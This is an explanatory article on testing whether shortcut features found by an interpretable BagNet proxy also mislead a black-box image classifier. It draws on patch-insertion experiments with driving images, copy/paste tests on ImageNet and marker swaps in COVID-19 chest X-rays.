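# Testing whether shortcuts found in a proxy model also drive a black-box network

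## Shortcuts, proxy models and networks that can only be queried

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. A neural network that depends on one can do well on ordinary test images and then fail in settings where the feature no longer predicts the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used each hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

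People who audit a black-box network often cannot look inside it. They can still train a second network, interpretable by design, on the same task, find image regions that mislead it, and test whether those regions also mislead the black-box network. *Patch Shortcuts* (Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues, 2021) tried this on street photographs, with networks trained to detect whether a picture contains a car. In one example, a model mistakes a patch of building window for part of a car. Framed glass looks a little like a windscreen, and streets with buildings may well have more parked cars than country roads, so a network could gain accuracy from either association.

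In this example, the network under test is the *black box*, meaning that the auditor can observe only its inputs and outputs. The readable network is the *proxy model*, a separate model for the same task, used only to find shortcuts that the black box may also have. The window is a *candidate patch*, a small image region that the proxy treats as strong evidence for a class the region does not belong to, and that nobody has yet tested on the black box.

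*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from TU Darmstadt, formally distinguishes a spurious correlation in the data from a model's use of it. A correlation between an input feature and the label is spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Some spurious correlations exist in the world (waterbirds spend more time near water), while others come from how someone collected the images, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. The survey uses "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Calling the feature itself a shortcut leaves open whether a particular network uses it, and inspecting the data cannot settle that.

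### What the auditor has to work with

Rosenzweig and colleagues assume that the auditor has the black box's training data, knows its task, and can submit any image and record the output. The auditor has no access to the network's weights or gradients, the derivatives that show how the output changes with each pixel.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor design inputs and analyse outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information. White-box access covers weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. Outside-the-box access covers information about the system's history and surroundings, including documentation, source code and training data. The auditor in the window example has black-box access and one valuable piece of outside-the-box access.

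That combination is slightly odd because even white-box access typically leaves out the training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the standard black-box investigator as an external regulator or a response team that arrives after an incident and needs the model holder's cooperation for anything deeper. Such an investigator would have to obtain the training set, or train the proxy on similar images and accept a looser link between the two networks. The auditor also needs to know what each patch shows, since a patch showing a bumper is not a shortcut for "car". The 2021 study had pixel-by-pixel labels for this.

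An auditor could probe the black box directly, without a proxy, by covering one part of an image after another and recording how the output changes. This takes one query per position, or 198 queries per image at the resolution of the 2021 study (a grid of 11 × 18 positions), whereas the proxy needs a single pass. Rosenzweig and colleagues give more weight to another advantage of their proxy, which is that it evaluates each patch independently of its position and of distant parts of the image.

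### How a BagNet works

The proxy is a BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge (2019) derived from ResNet-50, a standard fifty-layer image classifier, in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, so each layer computes a grid of values, and each value depends on a small window of the previous grid. A 3×3 convolution combines the values at a position and its eight neighbours, so each further 3×3 layer widens the area of the photograph that a value depends on. Near the end of ResNet-50, that area spans the whole picture. A 1×1 convolution combines only the values at a single position, so it doesn't widen the area. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of the 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 ones, which limits the area to q × q pixels, where q is 9, 17 or 33 depending on the version.

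In BagNet-33, the largest version, each position in the final grid covers a patch of the photograph 33 pixels wide. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) describes a network that opens with a 1×1 and a 3×3 convolution in place of ResNet's 7×7, and then keeps a 3×3 convolution only in the first block of each stage. The opening convolutions give a width of 3 pixels. The four stages then add 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels, because the grid becomes coarser and a step to the neighbouring position covers more of the photograph. The width therefore grows from 3 to 5, 9, 17 and finally 33 pixels.

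The network takes the whole image, and its small windows make this equivalent to splitting the image into patches, as Brendel and Bethge explain in *bag of local features models*, the code page for the architecture. The patches overlap. Rosenzweig and colleagues used images of 100 × 160 pixels and q = 17, so neighbouring patches start about eight pixels apart and share roughly half their area.

For each patch the network computes 2,048 numbers that describe its content. A linear classifier, which is a weighted sum plus a constant, turns these numbers into one score per class. The image's score for a class is the average of the patch scores. If $h_i$ stands for the 2,048 numbers of patch $i$, $w_c$ and $b_c$ for the weights and constant of class $c$, and $N$ for the number of patches, then

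$$s_{i,c} = w_c^{\top} h_i + b_c, \qquad z_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_{i,c}.$$

Here $z_c$ is the *logit*, the raw score that the network afterwards converts into a probability. Patch $i$ contributes exactly $s_{i,c}/N$ to it.

Most modern classifiers do the last two steps in the opposite order, averaging the descriptions first and classifying the average. Because both steps are linear, the result is the same:

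$$w_c^{\top}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\right) + b_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w_c^{\top} h_i + b_c\right).$$

Rosenzweig and colleagues only had to swap two layers to obtain a map of patch scores.

In an invented example, a street picture contains no car and has four patches that do not overlap. A positive image score means "car".

| Patch | Score for "car" | Contribution (score ÷ 4) |
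|---|---|---|
| Sky | −3 | −0.75 |
| Road | −1 | −0.25 |
| Wall | −2 | −0.50 |
| Window | +4 | +1.00 |
| **Whole image** | | **−0.50** |

The proxy correctly outputs "no car", although the window raises the score by exactly 1. Pasting a copy of the window over the road raises that patch's score from −1 to +4. The image score then rises by 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 to +0.75, and the output becomes "car". Pasting the copy over the sky instead would add 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75. Doing both adds 3, the sum of the separate effects, and gives +2.5. Brendel and Bethge state the general rule that, in a BagNet, the joint effect of several edits equals the sum of their separate effects as long as the edits lie more than q pixels apart.

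Two things limit this exactness. In a real BagNet the patches overlap, so a pasted window also adds edges to neighbouring patches and changes their scores, and the auditor needs another forward pass to get the total. Additivity also holds only for logits, not probabilities. With the usual logistic conversion, the extra 1.25 raises the probability of "car" from 0.38 to 0.68 in the toy picture, but would raise it only from 0.95 to 0.99 in a picture that already scored +3.

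The small patch size does more than the averaging to make the scores readable. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) applied the same decomposition to ordinary classifiers, with access to their internals, and found it mathematically valid but harder to interpret, because each position already contains information from elsewhere in the image. In two transformer-based networks, some position in the background scored highest for the object's class in about 90% of images. Covering the object reduced this figure to between 36% and 38%, so much of the apparent background evidence had come from the object itself. In a BagNet, the score for a 17-pixel patch cannot include evidence from outside that patch.

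The drawback is that a BagNet represents objects crudely. In Brendel and Bethge's example, five loose wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle would. Even so, on ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday photographs, the network's top five answers included the right class 87.6% of the time with 33-pixel patches and about 80.5% with 17-pixel patches.

### From the proxy to the black box

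The window's contribution of +1 was measured in the proxy. The black box in the 2021 study was an ordinary ResNet-50, which Rosenzweig and colleagues describe as loosely coupled to the proxy because the two networks share only the task and the data, not weights. Any feature that predicts "car" in the training images was therefore available to both networks. This is a reason to suspect that both use it, but whether they do has to be tested.

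Similar accuracy does not show that a proxy model and a black-box network use the same shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in a dataset where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the other two corners. A network could solve that task using at least three rules, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or location. All three work on test images of the same kind, so the test score doesn't show which rule the network learned. This network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes.

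In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect, in which several quite different models can describe the same data equally well. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) applies the idea to models of driving scenes. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) singles out the variety that matters most for auditors, "decision-basis multiplicity", in which models of comparable accuracy assign the same image to the same class on different evidence. Random starting weights and the order of the training images are typically enough to produce distinct networks with nearly identical accuracy, and a BagNet and a ResNet-50 also differ in architecture. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites D'Amour and colleagues, who found that predictors that performed equally well on held-out data diverged under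 stress tests and argued that such tests should decide which to trust.

A shortcut found in the proxy is therefore a hypothesis about the black box. Brendel and Bethge found similarities between BagNets and other networks, which makes such hypotheses more plausible in general but doesn't show that the black box relies on any particular patch. The proxy can also miss shortcuts that the black box uses, and testing the proxy's candidates won't reveal them. A BagNet discards the arrangement of its patches, so a shortcut based on an object's position, like the corners in the star-and-moon data, yields no candidate patch for the auditor to test.

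To test a candidate, the auditor edits images and queries the black box. In an *insertion test*, the auditor pastes the patch into another place or another picture, the *host image*, and records the change in the output. In a *removal test*, the auditor masks or replaces the patch where it naturally occurs. A *flip* is a change in the predicted class from right to wrong, and the *flip rate* is the share of tested edits that produce one. The auditor can count flips from class labels alone but needs a numerical score to measure smaller shifts, and Casper and colleagues already classify access to output probabilities as grey-box. Any edit leaves artificial edges, so the auditor also needs a *comparison patch*, edited in the same way but without the feature in question.

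### Susceptibility and reliance

If the pasted window flips the black box's answer, this shows *susceptibility*, meaning that pasting in the patch can mislead the network. It doesn't show *reliance*, which means using the feature to classify ordinary, unedited images. The difference hardly matters for a BagNet, because a patch has the same score wherever it appears, so pasting it in and taking it out both reveal that score. A network that combines information across the whole picture can have one property without the other. It might ignore windows on house fronts but respond to a window lying on the road, which no training image contained. Or it might use windows as one of many cues in ordinary street scenes, while a single pasted patch is too weak to change its answer.

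Testing which cue a network prefers when cues conflict can give a different answer from testing which cue it depends on, as a dispute about texture shows. Geirhos and colleagues blended the shape of one object with the texture of another and found that convolutional networks tended to classify the image by its texture. Many researchers concluded that these networks depend on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that a network may prefer a cue in a conflict because the cue is more salient there, and still depend mainly on something else in natural images. They suppressed one kind of feature at a time and measured the accuracy that remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy after they smoothed the texture away, but only 28% after they cut the image into a grid of small tiles and shuffled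 them, which destroys local shape. The disagreement is also partly about the test images. Burgert and colleagues fault the blended images for spreading texture over the background, which gives it more room than shape, but their own shuffled tiles are also unlike ordinary images.

Measuring reliance also requires a threshold. For backgrounds, *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) counts a case as reliance if the model correctly classifies an object on a background typical of its class, but switching to a background from a random class either changes the answer or lowers the true class's probability by at least 0.20. The paper separately treats cases where swapping the background has almost no effect but corrupting it still affects the model's response.

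Researchers can mean three different things when they say a shortcut is confirmed. The first is that pasting the candidate patch into host images flips the black box's answer. The second is that the patch also influences the black box's decisions on ordinary images where it occurs naturally. The third is that a test with a known error rate gave a positive result. Experimenters measure that rate on networks with a *planted shortcut*, which they built in themselves so that they know the right answer.

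## First view: a patch is a shortcut if pasting it changes the answer

If an auditor pastes a piece of a building onto an empty road and the network's answer changes to "car", anyone can see that the new answer is wrong without knowing how the network works, because the road still has no car on it. This is the main argument for treating a flip as confirmation that the patch is a shortcut. An audit is meant to find failures and a flip is a failure, so a procedure that produces many flips with little effort is a good one.

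Rosenzweig and colleagues nearly state this view themselves. After a first round of insertions, they preliminarily conclude that the proxy's shortcuts are also shortcuts for the black box because they are "able to provoke misclassifications". The work was part of KI Absicherung, a German project on safe AI for automated driving, and the patches suit that purpose. Much research on misleading patches optimises the pixels until the patch causes an error. Rosenzweig's team used unaltered pieces of street photographs and did not tune their size or position. Such patches are probably weaker, but a car's camera is more likely to capture something like them.

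### The driving images and the two networks

The photographs come from A2D2, an Audi dataset of 41,277 traffic images in which every pixel has a label such as "car" or "building". Rosenzweig and colleagues reduced it to two classes. An image counts as "car" if cars fill at least 2% of its pixels and as "no-car" if they fill 0.3% or less. They discarded the images in between, then shrank the rest to 100 × 160 pixels. At that size, 2% is 320 pixels, slightly more than one 17 × 17 patch. The 0.3% limit is 48 pixels, a square about seven pixels wide, so a "no-car" image can still contain a distant car.

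They deliberately simplified the task by training the network only on "car" or "no-car", so that the auditor could use the pixel labels to look up what a patch shows. A network trained to label every pixel would learn from the whole annotation, which would leave little to check it against.

A2D2 consists of driving sequences in which consecutive frames look much alike. The researchers cut each sequence into three equal parts and randomly assigned whole parts, 80% to training and 20% to testing, because randomly splitting single frames would have put near-copies of the training images into the test set.

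The black box, a ResNet-50, reached 0.9748 accuracy on the test images. The proxy, a BagNet with 17-pixel patches, reached 0.9695 with the same training settings except for a smaller batch size. The researchers had trained the ResNet-50 themselves but did not use its internals.

The black box's reported F1 score was 0.9556. This score combines the share of "car" answers that are right with the share of car images the black box finds. If it refers to the "car" class, as is usual, then it and the accuracy together imply that between 27% and 30% of the test images show cars, and that the black box mislabeled at most 3.5% of the other images as cars.

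### How the proxy's scores yield candidates

Rosenzweig and colleagues ran the BagNet on the whole test set, pooled all the "car" scores (198 per image), and kept the patches with the top 1% of scores, an average of about two per image.

Most high-scoring patches should show cars, and the pixel labels are used to remove them. If a patch's area contains any pixels labelled "car" or a related class, the patch is labelled "car" and removed. Otherwise, it gets the most common label in its area. The rule is strict because even a patch that shows only the corner of a bumper may deserve its high score.

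The top 1% is a relative threshold, so some patches always pass it, however well the proxy has learned the task. Some of these patches also survived the check against the pixel labels, which is more informative. Cars appear in over a quarter of the images, so a proxy that responded only to cars could have filled the top 1% with pieces of cars, and the check would have removed them all. Many of the surviving patches showed vegetation and other natural objects, buildings, or obstacles and trash, and edges were common. The two published examples are a group of trash cans and a curb.

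A candidate's own image then serves as the host, provided that it contains no car and at least one of the two networks correctly answers "no-car". The set therefore includes some images that the black box already gets wrong, but excludes those that both networks mistake for "car". The excluded images are of little use in an insertion test because there is no correct answer left to flip, but a shortcut common to both networks may already have caused errors in them without an inserted patch.

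### Pasting one patch into 198 places

Rosenzweig and colleagues paste a copy of each candidate patch into the image it came from, one copy at a time, at every position for which the BagNet computes a score. This gives 198 versions of the image, one of which is identical to the original because the patch lands on itself. An insertion succeeds if it changes the black box's answer.

The BagNet gives a patch the same score anywhere in the picture, but a ResNet-50 may not. In earlier experiments, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos moved objects around within images and found that this affected the detection of other objects far away. Testing the patch at every grid position avoids having to guess where it will work.

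Pasting a patch into the image it came from keeps the camera, weather and light the same. But that image already contains the feature, so the experiment measures the effect of adding another copy elsewhere in the image. The black box had correctly classified most of these images as "no-car" with the original patch visible.

Testing each candidate patch takes 198 queries, so the proxy saves queries only by narrowing down which patches to try. Pasting every patch of an image into every position would take 198 × 198 = 39,204 queries per image.

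### How often the answer changed

The first results compare the share of "no-car" images that each network called "car" before and after the insertions.

| Network | Original images | After pasting candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Black box (ResNet-50) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Proxy (BagNet) | 0.37 | 0.65 |

The black box's false alarms doubled. On images that do show cars, both networks were almost always right before and after, as one would expect when the edit adds evidence for "car". (It is unclear which images these are, because the published definition of the host set admits only car-free ones.)

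The 0.10 in the first column is the black box's error rate on images that contain a candidate patch, roughly three times its false-alarm rate on car-free test images as a whole, which was at most about 3.5%. The true gap may be larger, since the host set excludes images that both networks got wrong. This could mean that the patches mislead the black box where they occur naturally. But street scenes with car-like patches may resemble car scenes in many other ways, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the patch from that of the rest of the scene.

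To check whether any pasted square would cause the same ten extra false alarms per hundred edited images, Rosenzweig and colleagues ran the grid again with three kinds of comparison patch. The random patches are car-free pieces of the same images, drawn from the 50% quantile of the proxy's scores. The mean-coloured patches are the candidates with every pixel replaced by the patch's average colour, and the shuffled patches are the candidates with their pixels in random order. The patches came from 96 images. The table gives the mean number of flips per image, with the median in brackets, and the mean as a share of the 198 positions.

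| Patch pasted in | Black box: flips | Black box: share | Proxy: flips | Proxy: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 20.59 (17.00) | 10.4% | 67.42 (28.50) | 34.1% |
| Random | 11.86 (7.00) | 6.0% | 10.65 (1.00) | 5.4% |
| Candidate, mean-coloured | 7.98 (1.67) | 4.0% | 16.84 (3.50) | 8.5% |
| Candidate, pixels shuffled | 5.27 (1.25) | 2.7% | 12.24 (1.00) | 6.2% |

Candidates flipped the black box's answer 1.7 times as often as random patches by the mean, and 2.4 times as often by the median. The mean is more useful to an auditor who mainly wants to find failures with few queries. On average, candidates produced one failure every 9.6 queries, and random patches one every 16.7. The proxy therefore cuts the number of queries per failure by about two fifths, but it requires training a second network. An auditor who can easily run more queries could skip the proxy and paste random patches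 for a little longer.

On the proxy itself, candidates produced 6.3 times as many flips as random patches, a much larger advantage than on the black box. The researchers expected this gap because they had used the proxy's scores to choose the candidates.

The proxy's mean of 67 flips is more than twice its median, so a minority of images must have flipped at many positions. This is probably because a BagNet adds up its evidence, and a pasted patch contributes the same score wherever it lands. An image that was already close to "car" will then flip almost anywhere, while an image further away will hardly flip at all. A flip count therefore depends on how close the host image was to the threshold as well as how strong the patch is.

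The table gives median flip counts of 1.67 and 1.25, which whole-number counts cannot produce, so the researchers presumably averaged over several patches within an image first. They also write that the mean-coloured and shuffled patches did worse than even random ones. In the table, this is true for the black box, but on the proxy both did better than random patches.

The two tables agree well for the black box, with a rise of 10 percentage points in one and a flip rate of 10.4% in the other. They differ more for the proxy, at 28 points and 34.1%. The first table shows the net change, which is lower when an insertion corrects a false alarm, and the tables may also cover somewhat different images.

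Rosenzweig and colleagues describe several of these differences as significant but report no confidence intervals or formal test. Without the results for individual images, a reader cannot tell how much the gap between 20.59 and 11.86 would vary in another sample of 96. The 198 results from a single image are also not independent, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of queries.

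### Where in the picture the patches worked

The candidates came mostly from two triangular regions at the sides of the road, while the random patches came evenly from the whole image. Insertions had an effect mainly in the lower part of the image, where cars usually are, and almost none above street level. The most sensitive area was the lower left, where the oncoming lane is.

An average over all 198 positions thus combines places where flips almost never occur with places where they are frequent. If no insertion in the upper half had caused a flip, the candidates' overall rate of 10.4% would correspond to a rate of about 21% in the lower half. An auditor with few queries should start in the lower half, where insertions are also more realistic, since a trash can may well stand at the edge of a road but not in the sky.

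Candidate patches changed the answer in a wider range of positions than random patches did. Rosenzweig and colleagues take this as evidence that the candidates carry information the black box is sensitive to. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a patch that raises the "car" score by more will push the image over the threshold in more places. The wider spread may therefore add nothing to what the higher flip count already showed.

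If pasting a curb makes the black box answer "car" in the oncoming lane but has no effect elsewhere, an auditor can't call the curb alone a shortcut. The black box seems to combine what the patch looks like with where it is. The BagNet cannot represent this combination, and the researchers found it only because they tried every position in the grid.

### What Rosenzweig and colleagues concluded

Rosenzweig and colleagues conclude that their method finds a black box's vulnerabilities efficiently. They attribute most of the flips to the content of the patches and a smaller part to edge artefacts. The results for edited candidates fit this, since mean-coloured patches produced 39% as many flips as intact candidates, and shuffled ones 26%. But random patches of the street, which the proxy had given no particular reason to suspect, produced 58% as many. How much of the remaining difference comes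 from the patches' content depends on what each comparison can rule out.

They call the car task a toy task, but argue that an oversimplified problem is good enough for their aim of studying how a network reaches its answers. They suggest trying other datasets, harder tasks and other kinds of black box.

The need for pixel labels is a more practical obstacle, since few auditors will have them. The proposed workaround is to group the patches that matter most to the BagNet by similarity, so that a person can pick out the groups unrelated to the task. This would replace an automatic check with human judgement. For example, someone would have to decide whether a group of shiny, dark rectangles shows windows or windscreens.

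The third limit is that the proxy is only loosely coupled to the black box. The researchers expect that more shortcuts would carry over to the black box if the proxy were trained on its answers, as a student network is trained on a teacher's, but they did not test this.

They also suggest that developers could paste confirmed patches into training images so that the network learns to ignore them, or compute a "shortcut exploitation score" to compare networks. The score would have the same problem as the flip counts described above. A network whose outputs on car-free images are far from the threshold would get a good score even if the patches changed those outputs a lot.

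### Copy-and-paste tests on ImageNet

No later study appears to have repeated this procedure or applied it to another black box. The original results come from one dataset and, judging by the published description, one trained copy of each network.

In the closest later work, *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) pasted natural images into ImageNet photographs. They used no proxy and had access to the internals of the network under test. For each pair of source and target classes, they generated artificial patches that made the network mistake the source for the target. They then searched 265,457 natural images for those that produced the most similar internal activations. They excluded any image for which the network ranked the target among its ten most likely classes, which served roughly the same purpose as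 the pixel labels in the driving study. They then tried the 300 closest matches at random positions in 50 photographs of the source class and kept the ten that most increased the network's confidence in the target.

Their success rate is the share of photographs that the network assigns to the target class with the patch, minus the share it assigns to that class without the patch. The subtraction keeps the network's existing errors from being counted as effects of the patch.

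Casper and colleagues ran 5,000 such searches between classes that the network easily confuses. Of the 50,000 patches they kept, 3,451, or 6.9%, succeeded on at least half of the photographs. As a control, they cut patches from the middle of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same way. Of these, 10.4% met the same threshold, so the misleading patches were about two thirds as likely to meet it as patches showing the target. The method did much worse between unrelated classes. When they tried to make the network mistake clothing for traffic objects, only one patch in 1,000 succeeded on at least half of the photographs, although 54% fooled the network at least once.

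These results support the practical side of the first view. Pasting in ordinary pieces of photographs turns up failures that people can describe, such as the network calling envelopes cartons once a cat is in the picture. But the results also show that a single flip proves little. In all but one of the 5,000 searches, at least one patch fooled the network on at least one photograph, so if one flip were enough, nearly every pair of similar ImageNet classes would have a confirmed shortcut. The driving study has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a random piece of street flipped the black box at about 12 of 198 positions and a plain coloured square at 8. The first view is defensible only with a flip rate and a comparison, and Rosenzweig's team supplied both.

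Casper and colleagues also distinguish two causes of such failures. They attribute the envelope error to a bias in the dataset, presumably because photographs of cartons often include cats. In another example, pasting in black-and-white birds produces the answer "killer whale", and they suspect that the network represents the two animals similarly. Only the first error clearly involves a shortcut, meaning a predictive but irrelevant feature. In the second, the network may have learned a crude description of a real killer whale.

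The building window from the driving study could belong to either group. It might mislead the network because windows often appear near parked cars on built-up streets, or because it looks like a windscreen. Pasting it flips the answer in both cases. Someone who only wants a list of failures doesn't need to distinguish them, but the flip alone doesn't confirm that the window is a shortcut.

### Shortcuts that produce no flips

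Flip counts can also miss a shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses classifiers that have learned several shortcuts, using a simplified model in which the classifier adds up evidence from the genuine feature and each shortcut. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the genuine feature contributes 3 towards the right answer and two shortcuts contribute 2 each. On an ordinary image they all agree, and the score is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. If an auditor edits either shortcut alone to point to the wrong class, the score falls to 3 − 2 + 2 = 3 and the answer is still right. Editing both lowers the score to 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and the answer becomes wrong.

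Testing one shortcut at a time and counting how often the answer flips would miss both shortcuts, although together they outweigh the genuine feature. Measuring the change in score would have detected them, since each edit lowered the score by 4.

Alavi shows that this can happen when the genuine feature and the shortcuts always agree with the label in the training data. He reports the same pattern in image networks trained to tell cats from dogs, with four planted shortcuts such as a coloured tint and a border. Flips do better in the simplified model when the training data are noisy, because some single edit will then keep changing predictions until the remaining shortcuts, even together, are too weak to outweigh the genuine feature.

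The parallel with pasted patches is loose, because Alavi edits features already in the image, while an insertion test adds new material. But Rosenzweig and colleagues pasted only one patch at a time, so they would have missed any two patches that mislead the black box only in combination.

Alavi's own procedure measures how far an edit moves the score and compares this with the effect of edits known to be irrelevant, which requires numerical outputs. An auditor who receives only class labels could look for such combinations by pasting in two candidates at once, but trying one pair in every arrangement on the 198-position grid would take about 39,000 queries per image.

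## Second view: the patch must drive decisions on ordinary images

People who hold the second view call the curb a shortcut only if it influences the black box's answers on ordinary photographs, with the curb where curbs usually are. If the answer changes when a square of curb is pasted into the oncoming lane, they accept this as evidence that the network is susceptible to the patch, but not that it relies on it, because no car's camera will record such a street. A developer deciding whether to collect new training data or restrict where the system operates has to know which errors will occur in use.

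The 2021 design is especially open to this complaint. Every host image already contained the candidate patch, yet before Rosenzweig and colleagues pasted in a second copy, the black box classified 90% of the images as "no-car". In those images, the patch in its natural place was not enough to cause a misclassification.

But a correct answer doesn't show that the patch had no effect. The curb may have raised the network's score for "car" without reaching the threshold, and a second copy may then push the score over it, revealing an effect that the first copy already had. How much this shows about ordinary images depends on where the copy goes. If a trash can is moved a little way along the roadside, a flip is hard to dismiss because a camera could well record such a scene. A flip is easier to dismiss when the curb lies across a lane, which is where the black box was most sensitive.

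In the other 10% of host images, the black box wrongly answered "car" before any editing, with the candidate patch in view. Covering the patch and querying the network again would have tested more directly whether the false alarm depended on it. Rosenzweig and colleagues tested only insertions, though they mention related work by Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, who cut cars out of street scenes to see how this affected a network's labelling of the sidewalk.

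### What inserting, removing and swapping can show

An insertion test shows whether a feature can tip a decision, and a removal test shows whether a decision needed it. In a swap, the auditor exchanges the feature for its counterpart from the other class. This takes away evidence for one answer and supplies evidence for the other, so the effect is often larger. The picture also stays more normal, because there is no blank area. The drawback is that the auditor cannot tell how much of the change came from what went out and how much from what came in. (Pasting has a milder version of this problem, since a window pasted over the road also hides some road.)

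Insertion and removal can give opposite results for the same feature. Suppose a network reads chest X-rays but ignores the lungs. It scores an image +2, meaning "disease", if the image has a certain printed marker or a bright border, and −2, meaning "healthy", if it has neither. In the training data, all images of sick patients have both features and all images of healthy patients have neither, so the network makes no mistakes there.

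| Image | Marker | Bright border | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patient, unedited | yes | yes | +2 | disease |
| Sick patient, marker removed | no | yes | +2 | disease |
| Sick patient, both removed | no | no | −2 | healthy |
| Healthy patient, unedited | no | no | −2 | healthy |
| Healthy patient, marker inserted | yes | no | +2 | disease |

The marker passes the insertion test and fails the removal test. Measuring the score instead of counting flips doesn't help, because removing the marker alone doesn't change the score either. This makes the network harder to audit than Alavi's model of several shortcuts, where evidence from the shortcuts is summed and each edit changes the score on its own.

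Under a strict reading of the second view, the marker would not count as a shortcut, because removing it alone changes no decision on ordinary images. The border would not count either, for the same reason, even though the two features together decide every case. An auditor can avoid this mistake by removing both at once, but only if they already suspect both.

An auditor who only pastes patches can also make the opposite error and miss a feature on which every positive answer depends. If the network answers "disease" only when both the marker and the border are present, adding the marker to a healthy patient's image won't change the answer, but removing it from a sick patient's image will.

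### Swapping markers on chest X-rays

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups published networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high reported accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that several of them had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis. One such difference was the style of the laterality marker, the lettering on an X-ray that identifies the left or right side of the body.

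The researchers trained networks in the same way and first tested them on unedited images. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a network scores a random positive image above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.992 on new images from the training sources but only 0.76 on images from other hospitals. With a second pair of sources, it fell from 0.995 to 0.70. This drop is evidence from ordinary images, as the second view requires, but it doesn't identify the features responsible. To find candidates, the researchers made saliency maps, which use a network's gradients to mark the pixels that most affect its output. The maps often highlighted the markers.

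They then swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image and recorded the change in log odds, the logarithm of the odds that the network gives to COVID-19. For comparison, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times in each image.

| Image | Log odds before | Log odds after | Change | Empirical p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, given the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | −5.63 | 0.001 |
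| Negative, given the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | +13.85 | 0.005 |

The p-value is (r + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of random swaps and r is the number that had a larger effect than the marker swap in the same direction. So none of the 1,000 random swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker swap did, and four raised the negative image's score more than the marker swap did.

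In the negative image, the swap multiplied the odds of COVID-19 by about a million, from roughly one in a million to almost even. But if the network labels an image positive only above even odds, neither image's label changes, and someone counting label changes would have recorded two failures.

A single pair could be an unusually good example. The later version of the study, a chapter of DeGrave (2024), *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, adds a test on 20 randomly drawn images with markers, ten positive and ten negative. For each image, the researchers compared the size of the marker's effect with the average effect of 1,000 random swaps. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether positive or negative differences predominate. The test statistic was 0, meaning the marker had the larger effect in all 20 images,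 and the p-value was 8.86 × 10⁻⁵.

With 20 pairs, that is the lowest p-value the usual approximation can give. It shows that the result was consistent, but not how large the effect was. The comparison is also fairly lenient, because random swaps raise the score in some places and lower it in others, and these changes cancel when averaged. A marker could beat the average and still have less effect than many individual random swaps. The single-pair test is stricter in this respect, because it ranks the marker against each random swap separately.

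The marker swap comes closer to showing reliance than the pasted curb does. Both markers are real, and each replaces another marker. A hospital could have produced the edited image by using different lettering, which should not affect the network's assessment of the patient.

A second experiment supports the defence of copying patches within the same image. The patient's shoulders tended to reach the top edge of the picture in positive images and sit slightly lower in negative ones. When DeGrave and colleagues copied the shoulder region of a negative image to its own top corners, the log odds rose from −11.24 to −4.77. In a random sample of 20 negative images, this edit always raised the score more than the average random patch did. As in the driving study, the feature was already in the picture when the network first scored it. Copying the feature to a place where it predicted the label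 showed that the network had learned to use it. Since many real positive images have shoulders in that place, the result is also relevant to unedited images.

The researchers also cropped all images to the central 75%, which removed the text at the edges, and trained new networks on them. These did no better at other hospitals than the originals had. One explanation is that the markers had contributed little to the poor performance. DeGrave considers it more likely that the images contained many redundant shortcuts and that the new networks used others, such as the size of the lungs relative to the image. They would then resemble the invented network above, which can still use the border when the marker is removed. DeGrave's explanation fits the swap results, but the researchers didn't test it by also removing the other suspected shortcuts.

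### When the mask itself changes the answer

Removal tests have a technical weakness that could undermine the second view in practice. A convolutional network needs a complete rectangular image, so the auditor must fill the space where a patch used to be, and the network may react to the filling. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this *missingness bias* in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*.

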